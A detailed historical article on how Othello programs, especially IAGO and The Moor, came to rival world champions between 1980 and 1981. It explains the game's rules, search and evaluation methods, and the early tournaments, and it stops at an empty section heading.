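# How Othello programs overtook the best human players, 1980 to 1997

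## The game of Othello and how a program plays it

Othello is a two-player board game, a modern version of the nineteenth-century game reversi. The players fill a 64-square board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Each move flips some of the opponent's discs to the mover's colour, and whoever has more discs at the end wins. In June 1980 a program called The Moor won one game against the reigning world champion, Hiroshi Inoue of Japan. In August 1997 another program, Logistello, played six games against the reigning world champion, Takeshi Murakami, and won all six.

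Goro Hasegawa invented the game after the war as a student in the Japanese town of Mito, using the black and white stones of go. According to his obituary in The Japan Times (2016), he later pitched the idea to the toy maker Tsukuda, which released it in 1973. Murakami (2000), in *Othello*, an article about the game and his own career, says that about a million sets sold in the first month and that the game was launched in America in 1976. So players outside Japan had only a few years' experience of the game when the first programs appeared.

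### The rules

Letters a to h name the columns from left to right, and numbers 1 to 8 name the rows from top to bottom, so a1 is the top left corner and h8 the bottom right. The game starts with black discs on d5 and e4 and white discs on d4 and e5. Black moves first.

To move, a player puts a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken straight line of opposing discs lies between the new disc and another disc of his own colour. He then flips every disc in that line. Lines run along rows, columns and diagonals, so one move can flip discs in up to eight directions. A move that flips nothing is illegal. The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* require the player to make every flip, including those that hurt his position.

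Rose (2005), in *Othello*, a strategy book by a former world champion, begins with these six moves:

| Move | Player | Square | Discs flipped | Black–White after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | f5 | e5 | 4–1 |
| 2 | White | f6 | e5 | 3–3 |
| 3 | Black | e6 | e5 | 5–2 |
| 4 | White | f4 | e4, f5 | 3–5 |
| 5 | Black | e3 | e4 | 5–4 |
| 6 | White | c5 | d5, e5 | 3–7 |

At move 4, White's new disc on f4 traps Black's disc on e4 against White's disc on d4, and Black's disc on f5 against White's disc on f6. The disc on e5 changes colour four times in six moves, and the lead keeps switching between the players, which is a first hint that an early lead is worth very little.

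A player who has a legal move must make one, however bad it is, and passes only when there is none. Much of Othello strategy follows from this obligation to move. The game ends when neither side can move, usually with the board full after 60 moves. The players then count their discs. A count of 46 white discs and 18 black ones is a 46–18 win for White, a disc difference of 28. Under world championship rules, any empty squares count for the winner, so a 32–29 win with three empty squares is recorded as 35–29.

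### Why most of the discs is a bad thing to have early

The player with the most discs at the end wins, so beginners try to flip as many as they can on every turn. Rose gives an example in which White has nine legal moves and chooses g3, which flips nine discs but increases Black's legal moves from seven to seventeen. Black replies at f7, leaving White only two legal moves, c8 and g7, each of which gives away a corner. White cannot pass while he has a legal move, so Black can eventually force him to give up the other corners too.

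A player's mobility is the number of legal moves he has. In the six-move example, Black's mobility after move 2 is four, because he can play c4, d3, e6 or f7. Every move must flip an enemy disc, so a player who owns nearly all the discs on the board may have almost no legal moves.

A player's moves come mostly from enemy frontier discs, which are discs next to an empty square. After move 6, for example, White's disc on d4 is next to the empty square c4, where Black can play to trap it against his own disc on e4. Black plays there at move 7 in the full game record in *Rules and notation*, the first chapter of Rose's book. In the beginner's example, seven of the nine discs that White flipped with g3 were frontier discs, and these gave Black his extra moves. Counting features of this kind gives an estimate of how many moves a player will have later, called his potential mobility.

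Rose also used a modern program, WZebra, to put a number on the cost of moving. He took a position from a common expert opening in which WZebra, looking 20 moves ahead, expected White to win by 1.73 discs after his best move. Then he let White move again straight away. The estimate dropped to a loss of 8.84 discs. In most games a free extra turn would be a present, and here it costs White more than ten discs. (Near the end of the game this stops being true, because by then players want to fill squares with discs that will stay theirs.)

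The player with fewer discs is not always ahead, because the position of the discs matters more than their number. Paul Rosenbloom, who wrote the program IAGO, reproduces an example in *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program* in which Black has 7 discs to White's 39 but only two legal moves, both of which let White take a corner.

Corners matter because nobody can ever flip a disc there. A white disc on h8 has no square beyond it, so Black cannot trap it even after taking both g8 and h7. It also protects white discs next to it along the edge. If White holds g8 and f8 as well, Black cannot get behind them along the bottom row, so all three discs are stable, meaning they will still be white when the game ends.

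Rosenbloom gives a general test for stability, based on the four lines through each square: a row, a column and two diagonals. The opponent can flip a disc only if one of these lines has one of his own discs on one side of it and an empty square on the other. If that can never happen on any of the four lines, the disc is stable. On an edge square, three of the lines stop at the border, so a disc there can be flipped only along the edge. This is why discs usually become stable first in a corner and then along the sides.

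The squares diagonally next to the corners (b2, g2, b7 and g7) are the X-squares. If White plays g7, Black can take the corner at h8 immediately only with a disc further up the diagonal, so that g7 is trapped between the two. In Rose's example, Black gets that disc by playing b5, which turns e5 black. White cannot turn it back on his next move, so Black then takes the corner. Rose considers an early X-square move almost certain to lose the adjacent corner.

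Strong players sometimes give up a corner on purpose. In the 1992 All Japan Championship, Hideshi Tamenori let his opponent, the former world champion Ken'ichi Ishii, take the corner at a1. After the exchange it was Ishii's turn, and he had one fewer safe move than before and almost none left. A program that takes corners whenever it can will misjudge such a position.

### How a program chooses a move

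The standard method is to look ahead. The program generates each legal move from the current position, then each reply to each move, and so on, building a game tree. A ply is one move by one player, so a program that considers its own move, the reply and its next move searches three plies. The program gives each position at the bottom of the tree a score, with higher scores better for the program, and passes the scores back up. It takes the highest score at positions where it is to move and the lowest where the opponent is to move, assuming the opponent will choose the move that is worst for the program.

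The lecture notes of Stanford CS221, an artificial intelligence course, contain a tree small enough to work by hand. The first player chooses A, B or C, and the opponent then chooses between two results:

| First player's choice | Results open to the opponent | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| A | −50 or 50 | −50 |
| B | 1 or 3 | 1 |
| C | −5 or 15 | −5 |

B is the right choice against an opponent who plays well.

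Alpha-beta search makes the same choice as a full search without reading all six numbers. Suppose the program starts with B, reads both results and finds that B is worth 1. It then goes on to C and reads −5. The opponent can hold C to −5 or less, which is already worse than B, so the second number under C can't change the choice, however large it is. The program skips it. After reading −50 under A, it skips the 50 for the same reason, so it reads only four numbers in total.

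How much this saves depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. If it starts with A instead, it has to read five of the six numbers. If it starts with B but reads the 15 before the −5 and the 50 before the −50, it saves nothing. Programmers therefore put a lot of effort into guessing which moves are good before searching them.

Alpha-beta saves a large amount of work in a real game. With b legal moves per turn, a full search to d plies has to evaluate about b^d final positions. Rosenbloom measured an average b of 9.9 for IAGO, which could evaluate about 10,000 final positions per move under tournament conditions. Since 9.9^4 is roughly 9,600, a full search would have stopped at four plies. Alpha-beta with good move ordering cut the effective b to 4.0, and IAGO reached an average of 6.3 plies in the same time.

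A program also has to manage its clock. A tournament game of that period gave each side 30 minutes, or about one minute per move, and the program cannot know in advance how deep it can search in that time. It therefore uses iterative deepening, searching everything to one ply, then starting again and searching to two, then three, until its time runs out. This way it always has a reasonable move ready. The repetition adds little time. If each extra ply takes four times as long as the one before, all the earlier searches together take about a third as long as the last. The earlier searches also show which moves look best so far, and searching those first makes alpha-beta effective.

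Except near the end of the game, the search stops long before anyone has won, so the program needs an evaluation function, a formula that estimates from the board alone how good a position is. The most obvious formula, the difference between the players' disc counts, works poorly. Fisher's (2019) lecture slides on Othello use real positions to show three lines of play, each three plies deep. Black leads 5–2 at the end of all three, so disc difference gives no reason to prefer any of them.

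A better formula gives each square a weight and adds up

V = Σ w(s) · x(s),

where w(s) is the weight of square s, and x(s) is 1 if the program has a disc there, −1 if the opponent does and 0 if the square is empty. Corners get large positive weights and X-squares negative ones. This stops a program from throwing away corners for nothing, but fixed weights take no account of circumstances. An X-square is dangerous because of the empty corner beside it, and the penalty makes little sense once somebody holds that corner. The formula also ignores mobility entirely.

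Stronger programs calculate stability, mobility and potential mobility directly and combine them in a weighted sum. Rosenbloom warns that a slow calculation at the bottom of the search tree can reduce the search depth by a ply or more, so a programmer has to decide whether each piece of knowledge is worth the lost depth.

Near the end of the game, the program no longer needs estimates. With n empty squares there are at most n! orders in which to fill them, or 3,628,800 for ten empties. The program has to search far fewer, because most empty squares are not legal moves at any given moment and alpha-beta removes many of the remaining lines. It can therefore search to the last disc and play a move that is provably best, which is called endgame solving. A program can solve for the best final score, or only for whether it can win, draw or lose. Solving for the outcome alone is easier because the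 search can stop at the first winning move, and IAGO could do it about two moves earlier in the game than it could solve for the score.

A program is furthest from such certainty in the opening, where it can use an opening book, a stored collection of early positions with moves worked out in advance. Black's four possible first moves are mirror images of each other, so a book needs only one of them. White then has three replies, named after the direction of the flip: perpendicular, diagonal (f6 in the game above) and parallel, which experts consider inferior. While the game stays in the book, the program can play instantly and save its time for the middle game.

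### What a world champion was

Othello had national and world titles but no professional circuit. Japan held its first national championship in 1973, and five players from five countries competed in the first world championship in Tokyo in October 1977. According to the World Othello Federation's *WOC history*, Inoue became world champion after five games, winning all four in the first stage and then beating Thomas Heiberg of Norway 34–30 in the final.

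The companies that sold Othello ran the world championship, and their local licensees paid for travel and hotels, according to the World Othello Federation's *The W.O.C. story*. Each country sent only its national champion. *The W.O.C. story* says this limit lasted until 1994, but the federation's *World Othello Championship* lists three players per country from 1987, when the field reached 21 players after a decade of five to nine. The limit affected Japan most. Murakami writes that Japan had by far the most serious tournament players, with several thousand entering its national championship every year, and the runner-up there may well have been stronger than most players at the world championship.

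The champion was therefore certainly one of the best players alive, though not necessarily the best. Murakami reached the semifinals in 1988 and then took eight years to qualify again. In 2000, when he wrote about his career, he was a two-time world champion and taught English at a high school in Tokyo.

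## The first programs and The Moor's win over Hiroshi Inoue, 1977 to 1980

The first Othello programs were hobby projects. The earliest known mention of one in print is in Martin Gardner's April 1977 column in Scientific American, which referred to a program by N. J. D. Jacobs. By the end of that year, American computer magazines had printed complete programs for readers to type in.

*Othello, a New Ancient Game* (Duda, 1977) gave readers of BYTE magazine a program in BASIC, the usual language of home computers. The program had two levels of play, elementary and simple, and broke ties between moves at random. Duda expected his readers to beat it. He recommended the elementary level to anyone who couldn't bear to lose to a computer, and predicted that the others would get tired of winning and start improving the code. In his sample game, the human won 44–20, even though each side finished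 with two corners.

### Counting discs and ranking squares

Tim Quinlan's program for Mad Hatter Software chose moves in the simplest way, by flipping as many discs as possible. Peter Frey, a psychologist at Northwestern University, wanted to write a program that chose moves the way people do. He described the work in BYTE's July 1980 issue, *Computers and Education*. His student Steven Grady found five volunteers who had never played Othello and asked them to report their thoughts as they learned.

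All five volunteers began by trying to flip as many discs as possible and gave this up after a game or two. They noticed the value of edges and corners, and from this worked out that the squares next to a corner are dangerous. One volunteer had most of these ideas by the third game, while another needed eight.

Frey turned the ideas into a list of the 60 squares that are empty at the start, in order of preference:

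| Place in the list | Squares |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | The corners |
| 5–12 | Edge squares two away from a corner, such as c1 |
| 13–16 | c3, f3, c6 and f6 |
| 17–24 | The middle squares of each edge, such as d1 |
| 25–32 | Squares beside the starting discs, such as d3 |
| 33–40 | Middle squares one row in from the edge, such as d2 |
| 41–48 | The squares on either side of those, such as c2 |
| 49–56 | Edge squares next to a corner, such as b1 |
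| 57–60 | The X-squares |

The program went down the list and played on the first square where it had a legal move. It didn't look ahead or count how many discs the move would flip.

Even testing whether a move was legal took some thought on a small machine. Frey stored the board as 100 numbers, one for each of the 64 squares and 36 for an imaginary border around them. Empty squares were 0, the program's discs were 1, the opponent's discs were 2 and the border was 9. Adding 1 to a square's number gave the square to its right and adding 10 gave the square above, so each of the eight directions had its own fixed step. To test an empty square, the program took one step in each direction. If it found a 2, it continued in that direction until the 2s stopped. If the next number was a 1, the move was legal and flipped every 2 on the way. At the start of the game, for example, square 44 holds a 2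 and square 45 holds a 1, so the program can play at 43.

The list beat Quinlan's program 57–7 in a game, taking about a fifth as long to choose its moves. Frey wrote that it would regularly beat experienced children, adult beginners and many commercial Othello programs, but would be no match for a serious player. The commercial programs that would lose to it must have been weak, since his volunteers had picked up most of what was in the list within eight games.

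A list like this accounts only for the square where the new disc goes. The weighted sum from the previous section is a little better because it also accounts for the discs that a move flips. Rosenbloom calls this the weighted square strategy in *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program* and cites Peter Maggs's November 1979 article in BYTE for a typical example. Some programs kept the weights constant, while more elaborate ones changed them during the game. The first version of IAGO to enter a tournament also used the strategy.

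### When a home computer beat a mainframe

Looking ahead didn't guarantee good play either. Ed Wright's FORTRAN program, which Creative Computing magazine published at the end of 1977, searched a game tree and ran on a Control Data 6600, a large and expensive mainframe. Yet Frey wrote in BYTE that it regularly lost to his own program on a TRS-80, a home computer. He blamed a gap in its knowledge, since it readily played on edge squares next to an empty corner.

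His analysis shows why this is so damaging. Suppose a program has a disc on b1 and the rest of the top edge is empty. The opponent plays e1. If the program then plays elsewhere, the opponent plays c1, threatening to take the corner at a1 by trapping the disc on b1. The program can answer with d1, which flips c1 back, but the opponent still has the disc on e1 and can take a1 anyway, trapping b1, c1 and d1.

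The program can avoid this only if it can answer e1 at once with c1 or d1. The opponent has an even better move in f1, after which Frey found no reply that saves the corner. (All this assumes that the moves are legal, which depends on the discs further in.)

In the e1 line, the corner is taken on the sixth ply, counting the move to b1 as the first. A program that searches only four or five plies will therefore not detect the danger of b1. A programmer who knows about it can write a rule against the move that takes almost no time to run, which is how a program on a cheap machine could beat one on an expensive machine.

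Frey's full program contained much more than the list, including scores for several hundred arrangements of discs along an edge. These scores were an early, hand-made form of the pattern tables in later programs. Frey called the program's play "fairly decent" and offered it to readers on cassette for $12.

He also advised programmers to choose the move that flips the fewest discs when moves were otherwise equal, the opposite of what his volunteers did in their first games. Rosenbloom considered the number of discs only a rough substitute for mobility. Frey also recommended solving the endgame, but he thought this was feasible only with about six to eight empty squares left.

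### The Northwestern tournament

In June 1980 Frey organised a tournament at Northwestern and invited six programs and two people, the finalists of the 1979 world championship in Rome. Inoue had beaten Jonathan Cerf, the American champion, in that final to win his second world title.

Cerf was a New Yorker who wrote arithmetic books for a living. In November 1979 Sports Illustrated reported that he had won the American title by beating Carol Jacobs 51–13 and 48–16. Jacobs, a mathematics teacher who had been champion for the previous two years, had used a computer to improve her game that year.

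Cerf didn't think he was in the same class as Inoue. In the World Othello Federation's *Interview with Jonathan Cerf* (2025), he recalled feeling that the best 500 players in the world were all Japanese, and he attributed his place in the final in Rome to the limit of one player per country. Inoue's result against the programs is therefore better evidence of their strength than Cerf's.

Rosenbloom entered IAGO, which ran on a DEC mainframe at Carnegie Mellon University. He reports in *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program* that it lost to both humans and, against other programs, won three games, lost one and drew one. It finished fifth. The two best programs ran on microcomputers. If Inoue and Cerf also finished ahead of IAGO, it was the third-best program, which would explain why some later accounts put it in third place.

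Inoue beat IAGO 43–21, and the game shows the weakness of weights that ignore mobility. Near the end, IAGO ran out of legal moves, so Inoue played six times in a row, at c8, h8, g7, a7, a1 and a2. Two of these squares, h8 and a1, are corners. Weight tables typically penalize squares next to corners, such as g7, a7 and a2, but Inoue could fill them safely because IAGO had no legal reply.

Inoue and Cerf each lost to a program as well. Rosenbloom notes both defeats in his account of the tournament but gives neither the scores nor the names of the winning programs.

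### What is known about The Moor

According to later accounts, The Moor was the program that beat Inoue. They usually describe a six-game match in which The Moor won one game. This doesn't fit with a tournament of eight entrants, and it conflicts with the description of Logistello's 1997 match against Murakami as the first multi-game match between a world champion and a strong program.

IAGO's results suggest an explanation. It played seven games, two against humans and five against programs, which is exactly one against each of the other entrants. If everyone played everyone once, Inoue played six programs. He lost one of those six games, and someone could easily have mistaken them for a six-game match against The Moor. This is an inference, since no witness recorded it, but it fits all the numbers and leaves the 1997 match as the first of its kind. The Moor therefore most likely played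 Inoue once, in a tournament, and won.

The sources also disagree about who wrote the program with David Levy. Rosenbloom, writing in 1981, names Kevin O'Connell. The results of the January 1981 Santa Cruz tournament, printed in BYTE (1981), list Levy and O'Connell, representing Philidor Software of London. Later accounts name Mike Reeve instead of O'Connell. The two 1981 sources are closer to the events, but both describe the program that played at Santa Cruz, seven months after the win over Inoue, and Reeve may have worked on the earlier version.

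At Santa Cruz their program ran on a 2 MHz 6502 microprocessor, the same type of chip as in the Apple II. It won four games, lost four and came twelfth out of twenty, a surprisingly weak result for a program that had beaten the world champion the summer before. One of the losses was to an improved IAGO, and Rosenbloom concluded from that game that The Moor favored moves that gained more discs, though it probably didn't choose moves by disc count alone.

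The programmers may have changed the program in the meantime, or Inoue may have played below his usual level. Cerf told the World Othello Federation that he could only speculate about how he had once got a good position against Inoue. His best guess was that Inoue enjoyed experimenting with early moves, even in important games, because he trusted himself to recover later. That habit would have been riskier against a program that could search the last moves to the end of the game than against a person.

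### What people made of the result

The Moor beat Inoue in June 1980, before any foreign player had beaten a Japanese champion at a world championship. According to the World Othello Federation, Japanese players had won every championship undefeated until Cerf took the title in London later that year. Cerf recalled that no Japanese player had lost a game in international competition before then. He left out Inoue's loss in June, perhaps because he did not count a game against a program.

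He took his own defeats by computers more seriously. In the same interview, he remembered losing a public game to a program and immediately regretting that he had agreed to play, because he felt he was letting other human players down. He did not say where this happened, but it may well have been at Northwestern.

The players these programs were beating did not yet know the game well. Cerf described the players of 1980 as clever but not deeply knowledgeable. Frey wrote in BYTE that he had never met a modern Othello player who knew of the strategic ideas of the 1890s, when reversi was popular in England. Rosenbloom found the advice in the only English book on Othello more misleading than useful. These remarks come from Americans, however, and are little evidence of what Inoue and his rivals in Japan knew.

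The success of the microcomputers in the tournament convinced Rosenbloom that computing power did not decide games between Othello programs. After IAGO lost to both humans, he also concluded that fixed square weights, though good enough for a respectable score against other programs, would never produce high-level play, so he rebuilt his evaluation function around stability and mobility.

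## IAGO and the Santa Cruz tournament of 1981

Paul Rosenbloom was a graduate student in computer science at Carnegie Mellon when he began IAGO. He writes in *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program* that he had played about ten games of Othello before then, all against a very poor program that flipped as many discs as it could. After about five months of work, IAGO routinely beat everyone in his department who played it, including him.

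The version of IAGO that Paul Rosenbloom entered at Northwestern in June 1980 evaluated positions by giving each square a weight. Frey confirmed in BYTE a year later that it had come third among the programs, behind Frey's own and one by Dan and Kathe Spracklen. If The Moor was the program that beat Inoue at Northwestern, it therefore finished below IAGO.

Seven months later, the rebuilt IAGO won a tournament of twenty programs without losing a game. The new evaluation function was probably the main reason, although Rosenbloom had also moved the program to a newer DEC mainframe with twice as much memory.

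### Four terms

The new function scores a position by adding up four terms:

E = a(n) · edge stability + 36 · internal stability + c(n) · current mobility + 99 · potential mobility,

where n is the number of the move, from 1 to 60. Each term runs from −1,000 to 1,000 and is positive when the position favours IAGO. Two of the weights grow during the game:

a(n) = 312 + 6.24n

c(n) = 50 + 2n up to move 25, and 75 + n after that.

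| Move | Edge stability | Internal stability | Current mobility | Potential mobility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 374 | 36 | 70 | 99 |
| 25 | 468 | 36 | 100 | 99 |
| 45 | 593 | 36 | 120 | 99 |

Early in the game, the moves a player may get later count for more than the moves he has now. From move 25 onwards, the moves he has now count for more.

IAGO was built around mobility, but its edge weight is three to five times as large as the next largest. For much of the game neither side has secure edge squares, so the edge term stays near zero and mobility decides the choice of move. Once a player runs out of good moves and has to give up a corner, the edge term jumps and outweighs all the others. This happened in IAGO's game against Reversi Challenger, the Spracklens' program. The edge score hardly moved for 30 moves, then rose sharply when the search reached positions in which every move open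 to Reversi Challenger gave away a corner. IAGO won 60–3.

Rosenbloom first chose the weights by opinion. He then tried a limited number of variations by having different versions of IAGO play each other, and kept the best one. This method finds weights that work well against other versions of IAGO, but they may not be the ones that work best against people.

### The edge table

An edge has eight squares, each black, white or empty, so there are 3^8 = 6,561 possible arrangements. IAGO stored a value for each one in a table. Looking up an edge during a game took almost no time, however much work had gone into the value beforehand.

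Each value in the table assumes that Black moves next, because whose turn it is can matter more on an edge than the discs already there. In IAGO's loss to Inoue, it was Inoue's turn, and he played c8 and then h8, which made seven squares of the bottom edge permanently his. If it had been IAGO's turn, IAGO could have played c8 and secured seven squares for itself. When White moves next, the program swaps the colours, looks up the value in the same table and reverses its sign.

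Bruce Ladendorf, who helped Rosenbloom with the program, wrote the code that filled the table. It began by giving every arrangement a rough value, adding a weight for each black disc and subtracting one for each white disc:

| Square | Stable | Safe for one move | Can be flipped at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner (a1) | 700 | – | – |
| Next to the corner (b1) | 1,200 | 200 | −25 |
| Two from the corner (c1) | 1,000 | 200 | 75 |
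| Middle of the edge (d1) | 1,000 | 200 | 50 |

A corner seems to be worth less than the square next to it, but it belongs to two edges and so counts twice.

The code then worked backwards from full edges, whose rough values were already final because nothing on them could change. It moved on to edges with one empty square, then two, and so on down to the empty edge. For each arrangement, the code tried a black disc on every empty square, looked up the value of the resulting edge, and multiplied it by the probability that Black could make the move. If the move flipped a disc along the edge, it was legal, so the probability was 1. Otherwise, the move could be legal only if it flipped discs further inside the board, which the table did not cover. In that case, the code set the probability to 0 for a corner and estimated it from the neighbouring discs for other squares. The arrangement's new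 value was that of Black's best option, which could be to leave the edge alone.

Suppose Black has the corner at h1, White has the six squares from b1 to g1, and a1 is empty. Black can flip all six white discs by playing a1, so none of them is safe. The arrangement's rough value is 700 for Black's corner minus 200 for White's discs, or 500. Working backwards, the code raised this to 7,800, because a1 is certainly legal and leads to an entirely black edge, which is worth 7,800. Without the table, the program would have needed to search a ply to find this. After reaching the empty edge, the code went through the whole table again, making five passes in all.

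Rosenbloom considered the table too greedy. When he tried a less greedy one, IAGO played the edges better but did worse elsewhere, for a reason related to mobility.

The edge table also contained no information about X-squares, so IAGO evaluated them separately. When a player had a disc on an X-square next to an empty corner, the program placed an opposing disc in the corner, flipped the discs this captured along the two edges, and looked up the edges' new values. If these were worse for the player, IAGO took a weighted average of the edge values with and without the loss of the corner. The weight on losing the corner was 1 − n/120, where n is the move number, which gives 0.75 at move 30 and 0.5 at the end of the game. The weight should have been 1 when the opponent could take the corner immediately, but Rosenbloom accidentally left that test out of the program.

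IAGO could still play good X-square moves. If losing the corner would do little damage along the edges, the penalty was small, and a gain in mobility could outweigh it.

IAGO had no such correction for bad corner moves. Rosenbloom constructed a position in which White can take a1 whenever he likes, but taking it lets Black have the other three sides of the board. The table gives White a high score until he takes the corner, when the score drops sharply. Rosenbloom called this one of IAGO's major remaining weaknesses, and it came up again when he used the program to analyse a championship game.

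The internal stability term, with a weight of only 36, had very little effect. Starting from occupied corners, IAGO counted a disc as stable if, on each of the four lines through it, it was next to the border or a stable disc of the same colour. This method found only some of the stable discs inside the board, such as four out of twelve in one position from the Reversi Challenger game. In close games, there were seldom many stable discs inside the board before IAGO could solve the rest of the game.

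### Counting moves

For current mobility, IAGO counted the legal moves of both players. Squares open to only one player counted double, on the assumption that each player would get half of the squares open to both. With p as the count for the player whose position IAGO was scoring and o as the count for his opponent, the term was

1000 · (p − o) / (p + o + 2),

with any fraction dropped. If p is 4 and o is 1, this gives 1000 · 3/7, or 428. If p is 15 and o is 11, it gives 1000 · 4/28, or 142. A plain subtraction would prefer the second position, with its lead of four against three. But a player with eleven moves almost certainly has a decent one among them, while a player with only one has to make it whatever it costs him. At move 30, when the weight is 105, the 4-to-1 lead adds about 45,000 points to the evaluation and the 15-to-11 lead about 15,000.

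Counting legal moves took most of IAGO's evaluation time. Each player's count took 3.4 milliseconds and everything else took 0.5, for a total of 7.3 milliseconds per position. IAGO saved time by counting one player's moves a ply higher in the tree, where one count served about four final positions. This reduced the total to 0.5 + 3.4 + 3.4/4 = 4.75 milliseconds. IAGO also stopped counting once the result could no longer affect the choice of move, which reduced the total to 3.95 milliseconds.

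Potential mobility combined three simpler counts. For each player, IAGO counted the opponent's frontier discs, the empty squares next to the opponent's discs, and the pairs of an opposing disc and an empty square beside it. The position after Black opens with f5 shows how these counts differ. Black has four discs, on d5, e4, e5 and f5, and White has one, on d4.

| Count | For White | For Black |
|---|---|---|
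| Opposing frontier discs | 4 | 1 |
| Empty squares next to opposing discs | 13 | 5 |
| Pairs of an opposing disc and an empty square | 19 | 5 |

The square f4 is next to three black discs, so it adds one to White's count of empty squares and three to his count of pairs. A square that touches several opposing discs is more likely to become a legal move, so the count of pairs gives it more weight. White is behind 4–1 in discs here but well ahead on all three counts. For each count, IAGO put the two players' numbers through the same formula as before, then added up the results.

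None of the three counts includes whether the player has a disc at the far end of the line to trap the opposing discs. This is why the less greedy edge table had failed. The greedy table put IAGO's discs on the edges early, where they could serve as the far end of later moves. Without those discs, IAGO often had promising squares that it couldn't legally play on.

### Ordering the search

IAGO's average search depth of 6.3 plies means it finished the sixth ply and got through about three tenths of its own possible moves at the seventh. To find good moves to examine first, it saved the top three plies of the tree from each round of iterative deepening, sorted by how well the moves had done. Below those plies, it used what Rosenbloom called a response killer table.

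IAGO kept a table of possible replies to every move, each with a rating. A reply's rating rose a little whenever the reply was legal, and a lot whenever it was the best one or let the program skip the remaining replies. If h1 had been a very strong reply to g2 in one part of the search tree, IAGO would try h1 first when g2 came up in another. The program halved the ratings after each move of the actual game so that recent findings counted for more.

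Rosenbloom tested these methods on six positions from the 1980 world championship. He combined three amounts of saved tree with four ways of ordering the remaining moves, and measured the effective number of moves per turn that the search had to examine:

| Plies saved | Order on the board | Value of the square | Killers by move number | Killers by previous move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
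| 1 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.1 |

The lowest possible average for these positions was 3.9. The difference between 5.6 and 4.1 compounds with every ply, so over six plies a search averaging 5.6 examines about six and a half times as many positions. Most of the gain came from using a killer table of either kind. Six positions were too few to establish that IAGO's own version was better than the simpler one, which only recorded what had worked at the same move number.

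Searching deeper didn't guarantee stronger play. Rosenbloom notes that the two worst programs at Northwestern searched seven or eight plies, while the better ones searched four or five.

IAGO could usually determine whether a position was won, drawn or lost at move 46, with 15 moves to go, and find the best possible score at move 48, with 13 to go. This was about twice as far from the end as Frey had thought feasible. IAGO switched to these endgame searches using the rule of thumb that, in the time needed to extend an ordinary search by one ply, it could search five plies deeper for the exact score or seven plies deeper for the outcome alone. If it had time left after an eight-ply search, it could therefore solve for the score with 13 moves left or the outcome with 15. Scoring the final positions took little computation, because the program only had to check who had won or count the discs.

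### Twenty programs at Santa Cruz

Frey organised the second tournament at the University of California, Santa Cruz, on 17 and 18 January 1981. According to his report in BYTE, it had no budget and attracted twenty programs, more than any computer chess event had. No humans played this time. Cerf, by then the world champion, was the tournament director.

IAGO ran on a mainframe in Pittsburgh. Rosenbloom's sister Kate operated a terminal in one of the university's offices, connected to the mainframe by telephone. When two programs on distant mainframes played each other, each used the telephone in a different office, sometimes on a different floor, so messengers carried the moves between them.

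After each round, Frey's pairing program matched entrants with similar records, so the leaders soon had to play each other. IAGO won all eight of its games, including those against the four programs that finished right behind it. The top eight, with playoff games included, were:

| Place | Programmers | Machine | Won–lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paul Rosenbloom | DEC mainframe | 8–0 |
| 2 | Charles Heath | TRS-80 | 7–1 |
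| 3 | Dan and Kathe Spracklen | 6502 at 4 MHz | 7–3 |
| 4= | Peter Frey | TRS-80 | 7–4 |
| 4= | Larry Atkin and Peter Frey | 6502 at 2 MHz | 5–4 |
| 6 | Stephen Cheng | TRS-80 | 4–4 |
| 7 | Anders Kierulf | Commodore PET | 5–4 |
| 8 | Rob Phillips | Univac 11/40 | 5–4 |

Microcomputers took every place from second to seventh, while a program on a VAX, a much larger machine, came eighteenth. Frey's explanation was that programs on the large machines shared them with other users and were written in high-level languages, while the best microcomputer programs had a machine to themselves and were written in assembly language, which runs much faster. Othello also makes little use of what large computers did best, such as arithmetic with decimal fractions. Some of the microcomputers were also not quite standard. The Spracklens' processor ran at four times the speed of an Apple's and needed its own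 cooling unit.

IAGO had the same handicaps as the other mainframe programs and won anyway, which is decent evidence for its evaluation function and search.

Its game against The Moor shows the difference. After 30 moves, The Moor led 32–2. It also had hardly any legal moves, and nothing stopped IAGO from flipping the discs back. IAGO kept The Moor to a handful of choices at a time, sometimes all of them bad, and the position got steadily worse for it. IAGO played on X-squares at moves 29, 34 and 38, each time giving up a corner, and won 51–13. With fixed square weights, it would have counted all three of those moves against itself. (It was still a risky way to play, since a player who loses his last disc loses the game on the spot.)

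IAGO was lucky against Heath's program, Aldaron. At move 42, IAGO had eleven legal moves, and seven of them gave away a corner at once. Its mobility term counted a terrible move the same as a good one, so it had scored its position as favourable until move 40. The score fell sharply when the search got far enough to show that IAGO would have to play one of the bad moves. Aldaron, which classified squares in advance as acceptable or unacceptable, had a certain 34–30 win until it made a mistake at move 59, the second-last move, and IAGO won 34–30.

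This was Aldaron's only loss. Without the mistake, Aldaron would have finished 8–0 and IAGO 7–1, and Rosenbloom concedes in *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program* that in a sense he won the tournament by a fluke. IAGO won an unofficial rematch 40–24 with the colours reversed, but Rosenbloom couldn't tell whether the change of colours or the different opening was responsible. IAGO had no opening book and had fallen behind early in the first game.

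The two programs were therefore close, and the tournament doesn't establish which was better. The whole field had improved quickly. Frey thought any of the top eight programs at Santa Cruz could probably beat the one that had finished first at Northwestern seven months earlier.

### Cerf's verdict

Inoue and Cerf had each lost a game to a program at Northwestern. If Frey was right, eight programs were now better than the best of the Northwestern programs, so some of them may have been better than the champions too.

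Cerf wrote in Othello Quarterly, the American players' magazine, that the top programs from Santa Cruz were now "equal (if not superior) to the best human players". Rosenbloom quotes this on the first page of his paper, and it is the main support for the claim in the paper's title.

Cerf was well placed to judge because he had directed the tournament and played both Inoue and Mimura. According to BYTE, he had also practised against several of the programs and found that his endgame improved. Frey suggested that this might be the first time a program had played a complex strategy game well enough to be a useful practice partner for the game's world champion. But neither Frey nor Cerf reports the results of those practice games, and a champion can learn a lot about endgames from a program that he still beats.

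Rosenbloom tried to arrange a match. Cerf replied in the same article that his schedule was full and that he was "going to see to it that it remains that way" for the foreseeable future.

The champion may well have been avoiding a defeat he expected, but he also expected to lose to people, so he had reason to turn down any strong opponent. He told the World Othello Federation in 2025 that he had never felt he was a great player and had wanted to retire straight after winning in London. He played a few small tournaments so that his friends could face the world champion, then stopped in 1981.

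Programs did not play in human tournaments at the time, so IAGO had no other way to play against strong opponents. Its only games against champions were still the two that the old version had lost at Northwestern.

### IAGO and the 1980 final

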